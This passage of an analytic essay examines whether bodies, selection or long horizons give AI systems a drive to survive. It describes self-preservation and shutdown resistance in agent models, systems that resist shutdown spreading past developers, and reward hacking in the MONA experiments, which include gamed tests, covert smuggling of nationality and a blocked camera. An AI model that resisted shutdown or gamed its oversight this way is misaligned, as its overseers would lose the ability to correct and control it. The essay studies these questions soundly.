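Two 2011 papers by the computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring address that question more directly. The first, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, studies AIXI-like agents that can change their own code. It introduces the Simpleton Gambit, which offers an agent a very high reward if it turns itself into a program that can only repeat some default action. A utility maximiser would accept if the reward exceeded anything else it could get, as LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, and the rescue robot crosses the fire for the same reason.

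The second paper, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, changes the setup so that the environment can overwrite the agent's code and the agent can rewrite its own inputs with a device called a "delusion box". It compares four kinds of agent, which respectively seek reward, a particular goal, correct predictions and knowledge. It also defines a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 if not.

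Their strongest result concerns the reward-seeker in a special case where its code can only stay intact or become that of a simpleton, which always sets the box to give 0 reward. While its code is intact, the agent can set the box to give the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Over 100 steps, an agent that stays intact collects 100, and one that loses its code after 30 steps collects about 30. The total depends only on how long the code stays intact, so the best policy for collecting reward is also the best policy for surviving.

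Ring and Orseau expect the result to hold more generally, though they describe their findings as "statements" with "arguments" and give proofs only where they can. The result depends largely on the delusion box, which gives the agent maximum reward whatever happens outside, so the agent only has to avoid losing its code. Without the box, a reward-seeking agent's reward would depend on events in the outside world, and it might risk its code to influence them.

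The knowledge-seeker can't achieve its goal by using the box, because inputs it writes itself teach it nothing about the world. It still tries to survive, since it has to stay intelligent to learn, and the threat of losing its code makes it more cautious. But survival alone doesn't achieve its goal, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it does not reduce to a survival agent. Depending on its goal, the goal-seeker may first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, or it may pursue the goal in the outside world.

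These agents all protect their code. The model stores the code inside the environment but runs it on an infinitely fast computer outside, which nothing can damage. The result would still hold if the agent's body were destroyed, as long as its code survived. Orseau and Ring later proposed a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits inside the computation that produces its world. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

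### Having a body without being embodied

In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue that an embodied system continually takes part in forming, altering and maintaining its own body, as organisms do, and that merely having a body doesn't make a system embodied. Their example is a phone with a dying battery. Its designers can program it to emit increasingly urgent reminders, but nothing is at stake for the phone, which will work just as well if someone charges it tomorrow. Being able to break down isn't enough either, since whirlpools and soufflés do that. Beaulieu and Kriegman say that robots are generally subject to the forces acting on them and don't actively resist disorder, while people build and repair the robots. They conclude that a computer program that can't move could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

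This is a good reason not to assume that a machine with a body cares about it as an animal does, but it does not refute the instrumental argument. The rescue robot with an irreplaceable body and 150 worth of work ahead is the sort of machine Beaulieu and Kriegman have in mind, and its tasks still give it a reason to stay out of the fire. The phone example also doesn't cover every kind of damage, since a phone can recover from a flat battery but not from melting.

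### Is self-preservation built into artefacts?

Fourie (2025) makes the opposing case in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*. Fourie treats an AI system as an artefact whose ends come from outside, through design, training and use, while its materials keep their own properties, so silicon still conducts electricity and components still wear out. The argument relies on Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, meaning what is necessary for a given end. Wood has no tendency of its own towards sleep, but a bed made from it has to be stable and roughly level. In the same way, Fourie argues, an AI system with an imposed end, a long horizon and a particular environment will require certain enabling conditions, and these can produce robust instrumental tendencies that no designer asked for. Other such tendencies may arise by accident, when training, users and infrastructure interact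 unexpectedly. Fourie concludes that instrumental goals are features to manage, and that engineers can't remove them as they would a software bug.

The account explains well why a drive can appear without anyone programming it. If a robot trains on deliveries that fail whenever it is damaged, training will favour policies that avoid damage. But whether a drive is "necessary given an end" also depends on the robot's circumstances, as the rescue robot shows. Its later tasks are worth 150, but it needs to keep its body intact for them only while there is no replacement. Adding a spare body changes the robot's choice without altering its end, its materials or its program. Fourie accepts this dependence, and suggests shortening planning horizons to make self-preservation and resource acquisition less necessary. If that works, designers can remove a particular drive from a particular system, even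 if they can't rid every system of all instrumental tendencies.

Hypothetical necessity also doesn't determine who has to meet the condition. A rescue robot may need a working body for its later tasks, but a maintenance crew can provide one even if the robot does nothing to protect itself. To get from "the body must stay intact" to "the robot will keep it intact", Fourie needs a further premise about what the robot's training or design leads it to do.

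## Do living things show that a body brings a will to survive?

Living things are the best evidence that a body brings self-preservation with it. Every organism has a body in the strong sense that it must maintain that body or die, whereas a rescue robot can leave its upkeep to a maintenance crew. Nearly every organism also acts in ways that keep it alive. But natural selection shaped all of them, so it takes some work to tell whether the body or this shared history explains the behaviour.

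### Life as a system that makes itself

The case for the body comes mainly from enactivism, a school of thought which holds that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves going. Its central idea is autopoiesis, a word that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined in the early 1970s from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components it depends on and separates itself from its surroundings. In a cell, metabolism makes the fats and proteins of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals of metabolism close enough together to react. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts. A crystal isn't autopoietic either, because it doesn't rebuild itself, even though it can last for millions of years.

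In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued from metabolism that an organism's existence matters to it. An organism stays the same organism while replacing its matter, so it doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it does depend on a constant supply of new ones. Jonas called this "needful freedom". Unlike a stone, which keeps the same matter and persists without doing anything, an organism exists only as long as it keeps succeeding at taking in new matter.

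Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* describes a tension that the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed in 2005 between the two halves of autopoiesis. A cell must take in matter and energy to produce itself, so it would starve if it were completely sealed. But it must also remain distinct from its surroundings, and it would dissolve if it were completely open. Cells survive by regulating what crosses the membrane according to their internal needs and the conditions outside.

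Regulation matters to the argument because autopoiesis alone can't account for a cell doing well or badly, since a cell either produces itself or it doesn't. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore adds a requirement called adaptivity, which means the system must be able to regulate its states and its interactions with the environment to avoid heading toward death. For such a system, sugar is good and poison is bad well before either determines whether it lives or dies.

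On this view, survival is an end in itself and the source of all the organism's other values. Food, for example, is good because the organism has to go on living. Jaeger (2023) similarly holds in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that any organism's primary goal is to continue existing, that nobody gave it this goal, and that it can have the goal without thought or intention.

### What a machine would need in order to care

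Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that an AI system would care about its survival only if it had a body that maintained itself. Each part of that body would have to depend on the others, and all of them on exchanges with the outside. The whole would also have to be precarious, meaning that it could fail at any time. It would not need a humanoid shape. Di Paolo calls such a machine a "free artifact" and considers it conceivable.

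His example is a robot whose skills fade when it doesn't use them and which overheats when it does. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose an hour of work heats the robot by 4 degrees and adds 2 points of skill, while an hour of rest cools it by 6 degrees and removes 1 point. If it works for a fraction w of the time and spreads its rest evenly, it avoids overheating when

4w ≤ 6(1 − w), which means w ≤ 0.6,

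and it keeps its skills when

2w ≥ 1 − w, which means w ≥ 1/3.

Di Paolo imagines a robot that must work between 8 and about 14 hours a day. An owner who demanded 20 would destroy it. He imagines the robot asking whether a job could wait until tomorrow, and doubts that anyone could send it to Mars, since it would think the trip too risky and suggest that its owner go instead.

Today's language models are not in this position. Quanta Magazine points out that a chatbot's words do nothing to keep the underlying model in existence. To be autonomous in the enactive sense, the model would have to produce output that kept its structure from falling apart, so that saying the wrong thing would damage it.

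The same article reports the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's reply that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals people gave it. The article concludes that the enactive approach rules this out, because self-preservation has to be the core goal, not a subgoal.

That conclusion is half right. If enactivists are correct, a bacterium is not an example of instrumental convergence, because it doesn't start with some other aim and then find that living would help. Organisms are therefore poor evidence for what Hinton expects of machines, and a robot that uses its body as a replaceable tool lacks the feature that, on this account, makes organisms care. But this only removes an analogy that supporters of the instrumental argument might have used. The argument itself doesn't require caring in this sense, since the rescue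 robot stays out of the fire only when its calculations favour doing so.

### From needing to valuing

The enactive argument also has a weak step. If a system must maintain itself to exist, and it continues to exist, then it maintains itself, but this doesn't show that it values doing so.

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, make this point with a candle flame, which lasts only while it has wax and oxygen. The flame's make-up determines which parts of its surroundings affect it, so oxygen keeps it alight and nitrogen makes no difference. Yet nobody thinks the flame seeks or values oxygen. Enactivists say that sugar becomes food, something with significance, because of how a bacterium's body interacts with it. Villalobos and Ward reply that this kind of selective interaction is everywhere. For example, water in a mug absorbs material from the tea leaves but not from the bag.

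Villalobos and Ward also argue that if an organism is directed towards its environment, something other than its circular organisation must explain it. What an organism senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses, so sensing and acting form a loop. Enactivists say this loop gives the organism a point of view on the world, but Villalobos and Ward reply that a loop has no beginning, end or direction. They take this view from Maturana, who never accepted the purposive language that Varela's followers adopted. They leave open whether enactivists could justify that language on other grounds.

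Enactivists can use adaptivity to give a decent answer to the candle example. A flame shrinks when oxygen runs low, whereas a hungry bacterium swims toward food. A thermostat also regulates something, but it doesn't fall apart when the room gets cold. As far as we know, only living things both regulate themselves and depend on that regulation to exist, so this combination separates a bacterium from a flame and a thermostat.

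It is less clear that the body's precariousness produces the regulation. The biologist Julius Adler found in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food and ignores some that it can, because it responds to whatever fits its receptors. In the wild this usually leads it to food, but metabolism doesn't guarantee the match, and something must have tuned the receptors. Other bacteria, whose bodies are just as precarious, steer by their own energy levels, which is closer to what enactivists describe.

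Suppose an engineer builds a thousand of Di Paolo's robots and gives each a fixed working day, chosen at random between 0 and 24 hours. The robots don't monitor their temperature or their skills. About 267 of them happen to have working days between the two limits and keep running, while the other 733 break down. A visitor who arrives a year later sees only the working robots, all of which stay within their limits. Since all thousand had precarious bodies, the survivors don't show that such a body produces a drive to look after it, though the visitor may well conclude that it does.

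### Machines built to be vulnerable

If a precarious body isn't enough to give a machine a will to survive, engineers could also design the machine to regulate its own condition. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed this in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). The idea is based on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within the range in which it can live. They suggest building the robots from soft materials full of sensors, which could register a tear or a loss of pressure. Engineers usually make robots tougher, but Man and Damasio want to start by making them vulnerable. They hope that a machine that can be harmed would have an equivalent of feelings and would behave more intelligently as a result.

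The proposal is a design, so it can't yet show how such robots would behave. But a formal model of the same idea exists. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, let an agent's reward be the amount by which an action brings its internal state closer to a target. In a simplified form,

reward = (gap before the action) − (gap after the action).

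If a robot is rewarded for reducing the gap between its charge and a target of 80 per cent, charging from 50 to 70 per cent earns a reward of 20, because the gap falls from 30 to 10. Charging from 80 to 90 per cent earns −10. An agent trained on such rewards learns to look after itself, but not to charge beyond the target.

In a homeostatic robot, self-maintenance is the final goal, as enactivists say it is for organisms, but only because a designer wrote it into the reward. The designer must also decide what counts as the gap between the robot's charge and its target when the robot is off. If "off" counts as a gap of 100, the robot has a strong reason to avoid it. If "off" counts as no gap, a robot at 50 per cent charge with a target of 80 gains 30 by being switched off, and will prefer that to a long walk to the charger. The two robots can have exactly the same body, sensors and target.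 So homeostatic machines would show that engineers can build a vulnerable body with or without a drive to survive.

### Where survival and reproduction part

Animals have a drive to survive even though nobody designed a reward for them. The alternative explanation is that natural selection filtered them, much as the random working days filtered the robots, except that the surviving animals passed on the traits that had helped them. In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that all goal-directed behaviour in organisms stems from passing on genes. Staying alive became a central aim because animals generally have to survive to reproduce.

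For most animals at most times, enactivism and natural selection predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ when an animal can leave more descendants, or help its relatives leave more, by dying. Boudry names the honeybee's sting as one of the "well-understood exceptions". A worker's sting has barbs that catch in a mammal's skin, so when the bee pulls away, the sting tears out of her abdomen and she dies.

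The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, published in 1964, explains how selection can favour this. A gene for a costly act spreads when

r × B > C,

where C is the cost to the animal's own reproduction, B is the benefit to a relative's, and r is their relatedness. A worker bee rarely lays eggs, so the cost of her death is mostly the foraging and nursing she would have done for the same relatives she is defending. Relatedness then appears on both sides and roughly cancels out. Dying pays if it saves the colony more than her last few weeks of work would have added. The rescue robot does the same sum when a replacement body is available.

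An enactivist can answer that the colony is the system that maintains itself. The philosopher Evan Thompson, whom Villalobos and Ward quote, includes ant colonies among autonomous systems. This preserves a link between self-maintenance and survival, but only at the level of the colony. The individual bee still has a metabolism, a boundary and a precarious body, like any solitary insect, and she gives up her life. She is a counterexample to the claim that every agent with such a body puts its own survival first. Her death does not show that she is indifferent to survival, since on other days she eats, keeps warm and flees from wasps.

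Some animals that don't live in colonies also die when they breed. Male antechinuses, mouse-sized marsupials from Australia, mate frantically for one to three weeks while stress hormones destroy their immune systems, then all die. A female octopus stops eating while she guards her eggs and starves at around the time they hatch. Jerome Wodinsky (1977), in *Hormonal inhibition of feeding and death in Octopus*, removed a pair of small glands near the eyes of females that had laid eggs. The females abandoned their eggs, started eating again and lived much longer.

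The octopus seems to me the best of the biological cases because there is an experiment on it. The operation changed whether the animal fed herself but left her metabolism as precarious as before. This shows that the drive to survive depends on a mechanism that selection can switch off when the drive no longer helps reproduction. It doesn't show that a brooding octopus wants to die, or that she lacked the drive when she was younger and hid from sharks.

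Boudry also mentions the male praying mantis, which the female may eat after mating. This is a weaker example, because Lelito and Brown found in *Complicity or conflict over sexual cannibalism?* (2006) that males approach hungry females more cautiously. A male that is eaten may therefore have failed to escape rather than accepted death.

Jaeger accepts that organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves, and explains most such cases by the benefit to offspring and relatives. This explanation is reasonable, but it somewhat weakens the claim that staying alive is the primary goal simply because of how organisms make themselves. If that claim were true, facts about self-making should explain the exceptions, but the explanation relies on facts about reproduction.

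### People who don't protect their bodies

A rare condition called pain asymbolia also suggests that a person can have a body without the usual drive to protect it. People with the condition, which usually follows damage to the insula, a brain region, report that they feel pain but don't seem to mind it. Some smile when a doctor pricks them and hold out a hand for more. On the philosopher Nikola Grahek's reading, their pain has lost its unpleasantness. In *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015), the philosopher Colin Klein argues that they have lost something more general, the capacity to care about their bodily integrity. He points out that they also fail to react to threats that don't hurt, such as a raised fist.

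If Klein is right, a person can have a living body that repairs itself, know what is happening to it, and still not care whether it is damaged. If Grahek is right, the condition is much better evidence about pain than about self-preservation. Even on Klein's reading, the evidence comes from a small number of people with brain injuries. It shows that caring about the body depends on particular brain mechanisms, but not that a healthy animal could do without them for long. An animal that ignored every threat would probably leave few descendants.

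In body integrity dysphoria, a person has an intense and lasting wish for a disability, most often the amputation of a healthy limb. *Desire for amputation of a limb* (First, 2005) reports interviews with 52 people who had this wish. Nine had already had a limb removed, six of them by methods that risked their lives. The interviewees' most common reason for wanting an amputation was to correct a mismatch between their bodies and who they felt they really were.

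These people care a good deal about their bodies, but they do not want them whole and undamaged. They also do not want to die. The condition is therefore evidence against the idea that having a body brings a wish to keep it intact, but it is little evidence about the wish to stay alive. The selection account explains why the condition is rare but not why it exists.

### Would selection give machines the drives anyway?

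If natural selection explains the drive in animals, machines might acquire it in the same way. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they will. The argument adopts three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin laid down for natural selection, and adds two claims about what selection will do:

1. Variation: there are many AI systems, and they differ.
2. Inheritance: new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and build on what exists.
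3. Unequal success: some systems spread more than others because of their traits.
4. Weak human selection: companies and armies compete, so they can't afford to reject a system merely because it takes influence away from people.
5. Selfish traits help a system spread, and the conditions under which altruism evolves are unlikely to hold for advanced AI.

This list doesn't include a body, which seems correct. Tierra was a digital environment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The programs had no metabolism and nothing to repair, yet parasites evolved among them, and so did defences against those parasites.

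However, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. Such an AI may have no self-model and make no effort to stay on. So even if Hendrycks is right about which systems will spread, it doesn't follow that they will want to survive.

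The first three premises are easy to grant, but which traits will spread depends on the fourth. Suppose half of all AI systems inherit a tendency to resist shutdown, which lets them leave 1.2 copies for every one a compliant system leaves. In each round, developers find and discard some of the resisters.

| Resisters discarded each round | Copies left, compared with a compliant system | Resisters' share after ten rounds |
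|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 86% |
| 10% | 1.08 | 68% |
| 20% | 0.96 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.6% |

Lewontin's conditions hold in every row. With these numbers, developers win if they catch more than about one resister in six. If the resisters had a larger natural advantage, developers would have to catch more of them.

### Breeding and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on the difference between those rows. Selection can be more or less like the kind that shaped wild animals, and AI development differs from that kind in several ways. Developers make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small accidental ones. Good ideas pass between rival companies, so one system can inherit features from several lines of descent. Most importantly, people choose which systems to copy and which to drop.

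Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, which they define by control over reproduction. A dog that bites people may never get to breed, and over many generations this has made dogs meek and obedient. Lewontin's conditions for evolution by selection hold for dogs as well as for wolves. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree, but say that the distinction determines whether selection produces selfishness. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition that covers both kinds of selection to show that selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind natural selection.

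This is a good criticism, and Boudry and Friederich are careful about how far it goes. Domestication can produce dangerous traits, since people have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Market competition is a harder case, because it can produce results that no company intended. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, and argue that fierce competition between companies is still not blind selection. The comparison is most reassuring where buyers can see a fault, as they can when a plane crashes. They would be slower to notice an AI system that was slightly better than its rivals at keeping itself in use.

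A clever system might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system must already be selfish to do this, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Their answer works against the claim that selection alone produces selfishness, but it fails if the selfishness first comes from another source, such as training or an instrumental reason like that of Russell's coffee robot, because selection could then preserve it.

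In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. But they find the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring, because farmers selected for traits such as milk yield or corn cob size, which don't affect whether the farmer stays in charge. Developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which may be just what a system would need to escape human control.

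Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people have selected chess programs for cognitive capacity for decades, and that the programs now far surpass every grandmaster but are no harder to control. Ability can therefore grow a long way without a wish to escape. But selecting chess programs is different from selecting systems that can write software and understand their own situation. A chess program's ability is limited to the board, and it has no representation of its power supply or of the person who might cut it off, so it could not try to resist that person.

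Müller and colleagues also argue that control over AI is less centralized than the comparison suggests. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so even if its maker selected for docility, users may then select for virality or for getting past filters. Boudry answers that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either. He argues that breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, and that similar variety in selection makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. He adds that when an AI system bred to be addictive harms people, the harm comes from the intentions of those who sell it, as with cigarettes.

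I think Boudry is right on the narrow question of whether the selection is blind. But whether anyone is choosing matters less than whether they can see the trait in question. Müller and colleagues use the example of antibiotics to argue that imperfect control of something that evolves selects for whatever escapes the control. Suppose that one system in a hundred resists shutdown in a way developers never detect, and that it has the same 1.2 advantage over compliant systems. Even if the developers select carefully throughout, its type will make up about 6 per cent of the population after ten rounds and about 70 per cent after thirty.

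Both sides agree that the danger would grow if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich say that such systems might come to resist being switched off as people resist being killed. The outcome would still depend on the traits the systems started with. A commenter on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs are not wolves, and still wag their tails after generations without breeders. If AI systems planned their own successors, the process would also differ from evolution in the wild, because the systems could choose traits with foresight. Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect them to choose more blindly than human breeders do. But people would no longer be making the choices, and it was their preferences that made domestication reassuring.

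Boudry considers it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through accident or malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. He also writes that a desire for self-preservation must either be programmed directly or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection. These two options leave out ordinary training, which doesn't write a drive in by hand or take thousands of generations.

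### Machinery that maintains itself

The argument that comes closest to joining the enactive view with natural selection is one that Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen have developed in a series of essays under the name "substrate-needs convergence". The substrate is the material a system consists of. They consider machinery that no longer needs people because it can mine, manufacture, repair and learn for itself. Such machinery would have a body in the strong sense. Their argument has roughly these premises:

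1. Variation: the machinery's parts and code keep changing as it learns, wears out and makes replacements.
2. Inheritance: changes that help parts to last or to spread carry over into later parts.
3. Different needs: the conditions that suit machines differ from those that suit people. Chip production, for instance, involves extreme heat and toxic chemicals, while water and oxygen corrode metal.
4. Weak control: no control system, whether human or built into the machinery, can detect and correct all the effects that influence which parts persist.

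They conclude that over time the machinery will drift towards changing the world to suit the material it is made of, and that this will eventually make the planet unliveable for humans. No part of the machinery needs to want this. The process doesn't depend on the machines' final goals either, so giving them good goals would not be enough to stop it.

This is a genuine inevitability claim about strong embodiment, and it avoids the enactive leap from needing to valuing. It depends mostly on the second and fourth premises. In a factory that works from a stored design, wear on one gear doesn't pass to the next, and the design itself can be protected. If the factory keeps three copies, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption, a majority vote gets a given bit wrong only about three times in a trillion. The factory can also discard copies that fail a check before they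 have any descendants.

Landry and Ellen would answer that the important changes come not from copying errors but from learning and from the machinery's countless physical effects on its surroundings, which no stored design describes. They would add that the devices that check for errors also change. That is fair, but a control system doesn't need to correct every effect. It only needs to remove harmful effects as fast as they arise, as the developers in the earlier table did by catching one resister in six. To show that control must fail, Landry and Ellen would have to show that it can't reach even this threshold.

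Cells in the human body vary, pass on their mutations and compete, and a cell that divides without restraint has an immediate advantage. DNA repair, cell suicide and immune surveillance hold this in check for decades, even though they consist of the same changeable material. Sometimes they fail, and the result is cancer. So selection among the parts of a self-maintaining system is a real danger, as Landry and Ellen say, but the system can suppress it for a very long time. Their premises don't include a rate, so "eventually" could mean anything from a century to longer than the Earth will last.

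## Does a longer time horizon make survival worth more?

A long time horizon, the other feature said to make a drive to survive inevitable, makes survival worth more for many goals but not all. An agent that cares about the next century can lose far more if someone switches it off today than an agent that cares only about the next ten minutes. For other goals, a longer horizon adds almost nothing to the value of survival or gives the agent a stronger reason to stop.

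### What an agent would pay to keep running

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at each step while it is running and 0 once it is off. It has just received its reward for the present step, and someone is about to shut it down for good. If it pays a cost c now, it can prevent the shutdown and run forever. With a discount factor of γ, the rewards still to come are worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

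The agent should give up c to prevent the shutdown when γ/(1 − γ) is greater than c, which is the same as γ > c/(1 + c). If c is 9, the threshold is 0.9. An agent with γ = 0.8 values its future at 4 and lets the shutdown happen, while one with γ = 0.95 values it at 19 and prevents the shutdown.

If the reward is instead −1 per step, continuing to run is worth −γ/(1 − γ), so the agent does better if it stops. It would give up no reward to prevent a shutdown. If nobody were about to switch it off, it would give up as much as 9 units of reward to cause a shutdown when γ = 0.9, and as much as 99 when γ = 0.99.

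If the reward is again 1 per step but the task ends after three more steps, with no reward after that whether the agent is on or off, the agent can gain at most γ + γ² + γ³ by staying on.

| Discount factor | +1 per step, no end | −1 per step, no end | +1 per step, ends at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −9 | 2.44 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −99 | 2.94 |
| 0.999 | 999 | −999 | 2.99 |

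The value in the last column never exceeds 3, so this agent will not give up 9 however far-sighted it is. If it weighted every step equally up to a fixed planning horizon, a horizon of three thousand steps would give the same value as a horizon of three.

A longer horizon therefore increases how much an agent can gain or lose by continuing to run, while its goal determines whether it gains or loses and when the gains end. The same calculation applies when an agent gives something up now for resources that will help it later.

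When rewards are positive and never end, far-sightedness makes an agent more careful. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions: a safe one that earns 1, and a gamble that earns 2 but has an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, always playing safe is worth one and a half times as much as always gambling. If the gamble earned 3 instead, agents would play safe only if their γ was above 0.5 and would gamble if it was lower.

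But even this kind of agent may gain little by surviving if something else is likely to stop it soon. Suppose it can avert today's shutdown by giving up 9 units of reward, but then faces a 10 per cent chance of another shutdown at every later step. With γ = 0.99, continuing to run is worth about 8.2 instead of 99, so giving up 9 is no longer worthwhile.

A far-sighted agent can also need to survive for a long time without having much at stake. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent is rewarded only the first time it presses a button, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. With γ = 0.9 its best plan is to press at step 4, and with γ = 0.999 at step 32. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better, so no best plan exists. A longer horizon means this agent needs to stay on for longer, but the reward at stake never exceeds 1, and the agent has no use for survival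 after pressing the button.

### Death as a reward of zero

The agent that earns −1 per step prefers to stop because being off counts as 0. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter show that AIXI also values death at 0, even if nobody programs it to.

In Martin and colleagues' model, an agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and uses its whole history to choose the next action. It dies if the next observation and reward never arrive, because it then has nothing to act on. The chance of death is the amount by which AIXI's probabilities for the next observation and reward fall short of 1. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, because rewards that never arrive add nothing to its total.

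Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, because it lowers every option by the same amount. Here it does, because the reward for death stays at 0. If an agent can earn 0.3 or 0.8 at each step, both are better than death, but after the subtraction they become −0.7 and −0.2, which are worse than death.

The paper proves this for an agent that knows how its environment works. If no reward is negative and some available action has positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative and an action that is certain to kill it at once is available, the agent takes that action. The agent's intelligence and discount factor can be the same in both cases.

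Designers can remove the effect by making death an explicit state in the environment, with a reward that shifts along with the others. The result also depends on interpreting the missing probability as death, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. They also study an agent that assumes the worst about whatever its predictions leave out. If rewards range from −1 to 0, this agent would treat the missing probability as a reward of −1 forever and would have no reason to seek it out. They do not claim that such pessimism is justified.

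Much simpler systems show the same sensitivity. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built two environments in which an agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode early. Each step earns a reward of 1 in the first environment and −1 in the second. They tested programs that learn by imitating an expert, including three implementations of the same algorithm. Two of these tended to prolong the episode, so they matched the expert in the first environment and did worse than random in the second. The third tended to end the episode early, with the opposite results. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies "survival bias" and "termination bias", and traces both to an implicit reward of 0 for the final state. An observer who saw only the first two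 programs might mistake the effect of this software detail for a drive to survive.

### An agent that comes to expect survival

As with the coffee robot, how much an agent will give up to survive also depends on how likely it thinks a shutdown is. AIXI doesn't know at first how dangerous its world is. For simplicity, suppose it gives equal probability to a safe world and to one with a 10 per cent chance of death at every step. Each step it survives is slight evidence for the safe world. After it survives 20 steps, the probability it gives the dangerous world has fallen from 50 to about 11 per cent, and after 50 steps to about 0.5 per cent. This happens even if the world really is dangerous, because only the agent's death could correct the error, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

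Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step falls towards zero in the long run, given the actions it actually takes. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, an AIXI that keeps away from a cliff gets no evidence about jumping, so it may continue to believe that a jump would be fatal.

This weakens the link between a long horizon and self-protection. An AIXI that has survived many risky steps could be very far-sighted and still refuse to give up anything to protect itself from a real threat. Martin and colleagues caution that no computer can run AIXI, and that the agents people build may behave differently.

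They also tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They accept that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, since it might, for example, harm people to make them switch it off.

### Are short-sighted agents free of the drives?

With γ = 0, the agent in the first example places no value on its future and gives up nothing to protect it. This has long made short-sightedness, or myopia, attractive as a safety measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that an agent that maximises only its present reward has no incentive to carry out long-term plans. But the user then has to work out which present actions will bring good results later.

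A fairly short-sighted agent can still have reason to prevent its shutdown. If doing so reduces its reward by 0.05, the agent will do it whenever γ is above 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, so even an agent that gives tomorrow a tenth of the weight of today will do it. The first example also assumed that the agent had already received its reward for the present step. If the shutdown would come before that reward, even an agent with γ = 0 has a reason to prevent it, and a single step could be an hour's work.

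Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method based on myopia. Their target was multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the discounted sum of its present and future rewards. MONA keeps the present reward and replaces all the later ones with an overseer's approval:

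reward now + approval of the action.

The overseer bases the approval on how useful they expect the action to be later, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can therefore learn to take actions that help in the long run, but only if the overseer can see why they would. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, its present reward and the approval.

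They compared the two methods in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on tests that the researchers had held back.
- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. The ordinary model learned to smuggle it through in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not.
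- **Boxes and a camera.** An agent on a small grid earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

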